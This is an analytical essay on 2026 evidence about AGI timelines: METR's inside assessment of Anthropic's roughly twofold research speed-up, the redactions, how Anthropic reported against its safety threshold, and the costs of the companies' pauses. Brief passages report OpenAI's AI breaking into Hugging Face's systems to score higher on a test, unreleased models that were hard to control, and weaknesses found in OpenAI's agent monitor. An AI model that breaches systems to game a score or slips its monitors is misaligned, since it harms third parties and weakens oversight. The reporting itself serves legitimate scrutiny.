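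Of the developers' dates, Google DeepMind's has the strongest support from the public evidence. When Shah and colleagues published their paper in April 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about two hours. On METR's original trend, the horizon would have reached about 13 hours by November 2026, and METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is roughly three times that. Nobody has measured whether AI will reach the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical work, and the judgment tasks suggest that it is still far from that level in some of that work. But Shah and colleagues claimed only that such systems were plausible by 2030, and the case for that is stronger now than it was in April 2025.

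## What outsiders given inside access found

Public tests can't show whether the developers' private results point to earlier dates. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, saw some of the inside evidence in 2026. It read private versions of Anthropic's reports, and from August to October its staff worked with the company's data and researchers. Progress looked faster to them than it did from outside, as it should have if the private-evidence view is right, but Anthropic kept most of their reasons from being published.

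### The February risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In each report the company assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and one section covers models that automate research and development. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

In a May review, METR judged that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the less extreme possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research long before it could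 do all of it.

The review also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. Presumably this made the model look slightly less capable than the staff thought it was, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a company inflating its progress. But one miscounted answer could easily be an accident.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It had also received some non-public evidence, and in an updated version of the review it noted that Anthropic's case drew on internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. So in the spring, METR found facts that anyone could check more persuasive than Anthropic's argument.

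### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By the August report, the possibility METR had raised was the main issue. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI research acceleration, which is how many times faster AI progresses because AI systems help with the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version that took effect in July. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes, or expects to observe, its models' overall capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and AI's help is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

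The public version of the report put the company below that threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, and that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its speed.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

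In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

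METR published its main assessment the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. It got more access than it had expected, according to Brinsa, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

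Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some members disagreed, and the team wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction is important because models have done much worse at work that needs judgment.

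The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
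| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The range from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 comes mostly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

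METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

### What the unreleased models added

The assessment supports the private-evidence view most directly in its data on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Scores from those models kept rising at the faster pace seen with Mythos, which makes it much harder to defend the reassuring view that Mythos was a single jump, with about the same pace before and after it. Mowshowitz had always doubted that view, but he considers it a valid reading of the public record (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026, where RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems improving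 AI systems).

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways to see how much the trend lines influenced the impression it gave. (An Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did the redrawing.) dprkay accepts that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a moderate speed-up, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, matches the data quite well. If that's right, part of the measured doubling was a one-time gain, and readers shouldn't extrapolate it.

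The inside data surprised people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier after the assessment. Mowshowitz changed his mind only a little, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to short timelines, and he wonders why outsiders hadn't believed them.

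An outsider could fairly object that insiders would have made this claim whether or not it was true. METR's work is valuable because METR had much less reason to make the claim and might have found nothing to support it. But the work is evidence about only one company's pace over one year, and developers are claiming much more than that when they give dates for AGI.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

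A doubled pace would be better evidence about the next few years if AI caused it, since better models could then speed up the work further. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, with 80% as a rough guess. If that guess is right, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one instead of double.

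Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, according to Brinsa. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

After the assessment appeared, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress that doesn't involve help from AI, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments started in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the public index in 2024, around when the company introduced reasoning models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because they weren't good enough then. The pace of Anthropic's models didn't roughly double until late 2025, so Anthropic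 may simply have begun large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

This explanation fits the public data well and explains why each company sped up only once. But METR had information that nostalgebraist lacked, including internal measures of reinforcement learning and of the compute that went into each area of training. If Anthropic had only caught up with OpenAI's methods, METR would probably have seen it in those measures. The two accounts could both be partly true, since METR also thinks that causes other than AI were important at first. However, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, so readers have to weigh the two accounts without seeing those reasons.

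### From more code to faster research

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that the resulting speed-up in research would be much smaller than eightfold. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

The calculation has two steps, and the first goes from code to researchers. A researcher also reads, thinks, writes and plans experiments, so eight times the code isn't eight times the research. Kwa uses a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

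researcher's output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If b was one half and AI helped only with coding, a researcher who produces eight times as much code is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

The next step goes from researchers to research. Experiments need computing power as well as people, and AI assistance doesn't create more chips. Kwa borrows an estimate from Greenblatt:

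speed of research = researchers' productivity^0.55 × compute^0.45

If researchers become 2.8 times as productive but compute stays fixed, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double its speed with the same compute.

Researchers are roughly 2.8 to 3.1 times as productive under Kwa's formula, whether or not extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking. If it can't, coding must have become more than 20 times faster to explain the eightfold output, because researchers would have moved most of their hours to other work. If it can, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up would be enough.

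The code count is a weaker point because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function, and some of the extra code is of little use. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added perhaps 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. After correcting for this and assuming that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa estimates that researchers are only about twice as productive. By the second formula, research would then be 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when most of the code was already coming from AI. The analysis also leaves out any help AI gives with other work, which would raise the estimate.

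Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons in the other direction, from a doubled pace of progress to the labor it would require. Suppose that better software and more training compute each contributed one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, software must contribute three to double the total to four. If finding software improvements depends equally on labor and on compute for experiments, tripling the rate takes nine times the labor (3 × 3). Cotra's range for the increase in labor is four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra thinks researchers by now need help that multiplies their labor perhaps tenfold to keep up a doubled pace.

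Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people have been badly wrong about such speed-ups before. But the arithmetic shows that employees could feel 12 times faster at a company whose models are improving only twice as fast.

### What a doubled pace would do to a date

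METR didn't turn its estimate into a date for AGI, but a rough calculation shows how much the estimate could change one. Suppose an outsider thought in October 2025 that AGI was ten years away at the pace of progress then. If everything AGI requires has improved faster since, and continues to, the wait from that October is ten years divided by the speedup factor.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Wait from October 2025 | Arrival |
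|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 years | October 2035 |
| 1.3 times | 7.7 years | Mid-2033 |
| 2 times | 5 years | October 2030 |
| 3 times | 3.3 years | Early 2029 |

The figures that wouldn't have surprised METR therefore give arrival dates spanning about four years. Those dates also assume that everything improves at the rate METR measured on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. If judgment is improving more slowly, the wait could be much closer to the original ten years.

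It could also be much shorter, because the table assumes a constant pace. Cotra calculates that if better models keep speeding up the research that produces their successors, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR considered, so readers can't check this finding. In a July note on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) had said that the most uncertain relationship was how much a better model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. It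 couldn't rule out either a long, rapid acceleration or one that fades.

METR also reported that, as of October, AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. Anthropic predicted powerful AI for late 2026 or early 2027. The inside evidence supports the general claim that progress is fast and getting faster, but gives little support to the earliest of those dates.

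### The redacted evidence

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster.

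Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he conceded the redactions would make the work harder for outsiders to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details had commercial value and might help competitors learn to speed up their own research.

In the theory of withheld evidence, a company facing this kind of competitive harm may hide good news as well as bad. That doesn't show that every redaction was necessary. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and it had already said in its July note that the companies could release more of the relevant data. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

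The missing pages probably don't contain a clear answer, though. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Even after seeing the evidence, part of METR's team disagreed with the main conclusion.

### The direction of the discrepancy

In August, Anthropic gave the public a more modest picture of AI's effect on its research than it gave METR. People who think developers exaggerate would expect the opposite. Anthropic was seeking investors for its share sale, and its business plan relied on AI improving AI, so a statement that AI had doubled the speed of its research should have helped the offering.

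The discrepancy was small. The indicator was 1.97, below the threshold of 2, so the public sentence was true on that measure. But readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to the threshold, or that the company thought it might already have crossed it.

Safety policies create a different incentive. A company that declares it has crossed a threshold takes on obligations under its own policy, so it may prefer to report figures just below that threshold. If so, a commercial motive would lead a company to talk up AGI in essays but understate its progress in documents that could trigger those obligations. Anthropic's statements during 2026 allow a partial test of this.

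| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said in public about its acceleration |
|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview system card | "Well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI |
| August, risk report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Late September, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Early November, prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November, amended prospectus | It has met the threshold, on expected progress |

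The last statement appears in the amended filing for the share sale. Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, either expected or observed progress is enough. Relying on expected progress also let the company avoid contradicting its August report. Four days earlier, Cotra had argued that, based on METR's findings, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

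Some of this fits the theory that Anthropic was avoiding its own threshold. The September figure of at least 1.5 was lower than the 1.97 that one indicator had implied in the private August report, and the company stopped claiming to be below the threshold only around the time METR finished its work. The policy had changed shortly before, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research first among the changes since the previous report.

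But a company determined to hide that it had crossed the threshold wouldn't have written in a report for outside reviewers that it plausibly had, or let METR publish the 1.97 figure. Honest uncertainty could also explain the August wording, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high. The baseline in Anthropic's policy is the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, whereas METR's baseline was a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Measured against the policy's baseline, the acceleration could be somewhat less than 2.

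The November statement is hard to read as purely a sales pitch or purely an admission. It came nine days before trading began, so a critic could see it as a well-timed boast. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, and buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers may have had little choice but to make it. Neither incentive alone predicts the whole sequence. I'd expect a company that always exaggerated to have claimed the doubling in August, when it could cite a figure of 1.97.

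Another reason not to read too much into the threshold is that it counts only the acceleration that AI causes, not acceleration from ordinary growth in compute. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research could be moving about five times as fast as before when Anthropic reached the threshold.

### Whether METR is independent

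The writer SE Gyges objects that METR isn't independent of the companies it evaluates. The objection matters a good deal here because the key evidence is redacted, so readers have little to rely on except METR's word.

METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. This is its usual arrangement. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and those companies have also given it access and model use for its research. An evaluator that needs access for its next report has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, much as a stock analyst does when their bank hopes to win new clients. METR itself noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

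The evaluators' personal ties to the companies are closer than the lack of payment suggests. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Still, it is a mild example of Dave Karpf's prediction that evaluators would end up applying for jobs at the companies they judge.

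Until recently, Anthropic also had broader rights over what METR could publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in October that the company could have vetoed their review entirely. Anthropic requested no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This right protects against a misleading summary, but it can't show whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

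METR's behavior counts in its favor. It told the public in May that Anthropic hadn't made its case, and in November that the August wording was less informative than it should have been. Anthropic also had reasons to want both a high figure and a low one, so it is unclear which way a wish to please the company would push the estimate. I would worry more about selection bias, since people who join a group that studies dangerous AI may be readier than most to see acceleration, though these people hadn't expected much of it. The possibility of bias is a good reason to want a second team, with different funding and habits of mind, to examine the same data.

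### Unreleased models and the cryptography findings

Outsiders have had briefer looks at the companies' unreleased models. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Axios, these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

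This is weaker evidence than METR's. Employees may own shares, and calling a product "too powerful to release" makes it sound impressive even when the speaker is frightened of it. METR's chart suggests that unreleased models' lead over public ones varies a lot. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models scored within 1.7 points of public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. Another scored much higher. The models that worry employees may also be newer than any METR reviewed.

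Governments have been able to check a more specific claim. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

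The public cannot try the two companies' models, but Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). In this case, at least, a developer's claim about an unreleased model held up when checked by people with no evident reason to favor it.

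The findings are limited evidence about AGI. Bloomingbit (December 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that they don't break RSA-2048, a standard that banks use online. Cryptography is also close to pure mathematics, where AI was already strongest and where experts can verify a result without trusting whoever found it. Experts can't verify a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 in the same way. The episode makes it more believable that the companies have impressive private results, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can use those results to predict when AGI will arrive.

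### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

No outsider seems to have published a comparable assessment of acceleration at either of the other two companies. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, and Bot Mutiny reports that they found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. But they were testing whether OpenAI could catch a misbehaving agent, not how quickly its models were improving.

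The figures readers have on acceleration are OpenAI's own, such as its count of agents' workdays. Kwa's analysis gives good reason to treat that count, like lines of code, as an input that can grow much faster than research does. Google DeepMind appears to have published even less. When Hassabis shortened his AGI estimate in October to two to three years, outsiders could not tell whether he was reacting to Google's internal results or to the public results that had changed other people's minds.

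Anthropic's acceleration may not be typical. In nostalgebraist's reading of the public index, the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models increased once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since. If AI is now making OpenAI's research much faster, the effect either appears only in models it hasn't released or is too recent to have changed the trend.

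## What the companies have done at a cost to themselves

Anthropic could keep METR's best evidence private, but it can't hide how it uses its money and models. A sacrifice can show that a company is sincere, but not that it is right. In 2026, the developers did several things that look like large sacrifices, though some were smaller than they look.

### Capital spending

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026 by RAND, an American research organization, makes the argument for counting investment as evidence. Companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of everyday knowledge called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. RAND calls today's spending "skin in the game" that earlier waves of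 hype lacked. The comparison sets one project against several of the world's largest companies, but a fairer one would still show a very large gap.

RAND also gives reasons to be careful about treating spending as evidence. The firms that invest the most are often the ones making the boldest claims, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. A reader who gives Anthropic's date more weight because Anthropic announced it, and more again because Anthropic signed contracts that fit it, has counted one opinion twice. Firms that see only a modest chance of AGI may also spend because they fear a rival will get there first. And a few very rich companies may have few better uses for their money.

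Microsoft is one of the big spenders RAND identifies, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that AGI, as defined in the company's contract with OpenAI, would come soon. So a company can evidently spend on this scale without expecting AGI soon.

Much of the money also belongs to other people. By the time Anthropic's offering closed on 20 November, its banks had used their option to buy extra shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That was about $12 billion more than the figure reported on the first day. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of those shares, as Anthropic (2026) disclosed when it set the price, so nearly all the money went to the company. Google, which is far richer, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own build-out, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) treats as a threat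 to Anthropic's lead. If AGI doesn't arrive, outside investors would bear a large part of the loss. Founders and staff would lose too, since they hold on to most of their shares, but many would still be rich.

The spending could also pay off without AGI. Anthropic's prospectus showed $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Assuming the spending is spread over eight years, that is about $113 billion a year. Anthropic was aiming for up to $200 billion in annual revenue by 2028. Revenue close to that from coding agents and office software would cover the computing even if no system ever met Anthropic's definition of powerful AI. The commitments are good evidence that Anthropic expects demand to keep growing very fast, but it would have made much the same commitments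 if it expected powerful AI in 2035.

### June's warnings and share-sale filings

The calls to slow down are harder to explain as salesmanship, because a company seeking investment doesn't usually propose to make less progress. They began in earnest in June 2026, and critics noticed the timing. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within two weeks, both companies published warnings that AI was advancing faster than anyone could regulate it, released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools, and filed confidentially to sell shares.

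When Anthropic warned that AI could soon start improving itself, it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

Making the proposal required little sacrifice from Anthropic. According to a Fudan University summary, Anthropic wanted leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with verification, and argued that one company stopping alone would achieve much less. That argument may be right, but a company that promises to stop if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. Even then, it loses less than it would by pausing alone, because no rival pulls ahead. A company that thought AGI was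 30 years away could have signed the proposal without much worry.

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) lists the complaints that followed, including the obvious one that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, has 1,134 signatories, including 267 anonymous ones who presumably saw some risk in signing by name. The risk can't have been very great for a named Anthropic employee, since Amodei, the company's chief executive, had signed too.

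OpenAI stopped training for a time that summer after its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The emergency stop shows how capable and badly controlled the model was, but it is weak evidence of when OpenAI expects AGI, because any company would have done the same.

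### Two share listings

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The same day, Altman said in an interview that listing OpenAI's shares now would be "ill-advised", which delayed the listing until at least 2027. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. It had also agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months through August (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*).

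By postponing its listing, OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money while investors were enthusiastic, and its staff will have to wait longer to sell shares on the open market. But a company can delay a listing for many reasons, including weak accounts or a belief that the shares will be worth more later, so the delay has no clear connection to a date for AGI.

Gil Luria, a stock analyst, didn't expect investors to mind the slowdown talk much. He said they would worry only if the companies were "genuine" and stopped listing shares, buying computing power and training models, and "that's not what they're saying". But AI-related shares around the world fell the following Monday, as investors worried that a slowdown would hurt companies across the sector. Amodei had therefore taken some risk, with his company's share offering two months away.

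It's hard to find any lasting damage, though. In September Anthropic was considering raising as much as $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. It raised almost that much at $1.5 trillion, and Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the price was above the range it had given investors. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* attributes the limited valuation to slower revenue growth in the third quarter. This suggests that investors were concerned about growth mainly because of Anthropic's sales figures.

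### The November delay

Anthropic has taken the most concrete actions, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described on 30 November. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said it needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from such research to safety work.

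These steps go beyond what investors might have expected. In October, Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't pace the frontier on its own.

The training delay may have used up much of Anthropic's lead over its competitors, but the financial loss looks small. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, it has given up half of it. To estimate the financial loss, suppose the next model would raise revenue by 20%, an invented figure. With quarterly revenue at $16.8 billion, as in the third quarter, six weeks without that increase would cost about $1.6 billion, or 0.1% of what investors thought the company was worth.

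Anthropic's pause in pretraining may not have left its computers idle. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would use the time for later stages of training. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Both arguments are reasonable, and outsiders can't check who is right.

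The pause in releases could be more expensive, because it has no end date and Anthropic reportedly has models much stronger than its public ones that it could otherwise sell. But its own researchers can keep using an unreleased model after 14 days, so the company gives up revenue but keeps most of its lead.

Investors don't seem to have treated any of this as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to Parekh, citing Reuters. That added roughly $130 billion to the company's value, more than 80 times the hypothetical loss above. One morning's price is weak evidence, though, and the shares may have been recovering anyway after dipping below $83 the week before.

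The timing is less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic announced the delay ten days after collecting investors' money on 20 November, but its prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model (Radar Digital, *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training*, 2026). Anthropic attributed that delay to safeguards against theft of the model and warned that safety measures might slow its progress and its revenue. It isn't clear whether the filing and the essay describe the same delay, but in either case buyers of the shares had fair warning that Anthropic might delay a model for safety reasons.

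### How much time the measures buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed the essay but found the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay almost negligible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group's model estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

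The 14-day wait matters more if Anthropic keeps it up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable.

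| Measure | Status | Estimated median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Adopted by Anthropic | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Adopted as an experiment | 37 days to superintelligence (a single estimate) | Gould and Bostock |
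| 60- to 90-day wait | Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing for capability research, from January 2027 | Proposed by Larsen and Dean | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" (a rough estimate) | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates share a model or come from the same small group, so they don't confirm one another. They also assume that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development. Anyone who doubts that has reason to doubt the figures too, but would have little reason to think the six-week delay gained much more than six weeks.

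### The critics' reading

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), written after the second essay, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer number than 50. On this view, the pause is a gesture that makes Anthropic look like the responsible company while requiring it to give up very little.

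In his essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which safe practices attract talented people and sometimes customers, so competitors feel pressure to copy them. He says many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. If he's right, Anthropic gets back part of what it spends on caution through better staff, and its caution is a less reliable sign of what it believes. Amodei also says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees about some decisions but not others, and thinks outside pressure forced a few.

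A less obvious problem with treating the pause as evidence about dates is that a company that doesn't expect AGI soon could do the same, and may lose less by it. If Anthropic secretly thought AI would develop slowly over decades, a six-week delay would hardly matter to it. Similarly, a company whose models gave its researchers little help would lose little by keeping a new one from them for 14 days. A company that thinks the race will be decided in the next year or two gives up far more through such delays, but it also has far more reason to be careful, so it might well accept them.

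### Lawsuits and government intervention

Alarming talk has hurt the companies in some ways they didn't choose. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, so he knew about the legal danger. Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for a waiver.

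The suit shows that the talk carried a real risk, since American courts can award triple damages in antitrust cases. But skeptics can use the subscribers' theory to argue that slowing down together is less of a sacrifice than slowing down alone. Competitors who all agree to produce less often all profit, and AI developers could save a lot of money on computing if none of them had to keep up with the others.

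The government can threaten revenue more immediately than the courts can. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A company that keeps telling officials its products may soon be dangerous makes such interventions easier to justify. Anthropic kept giving such warnings afterward, which is some evidence that they are not only marketing.

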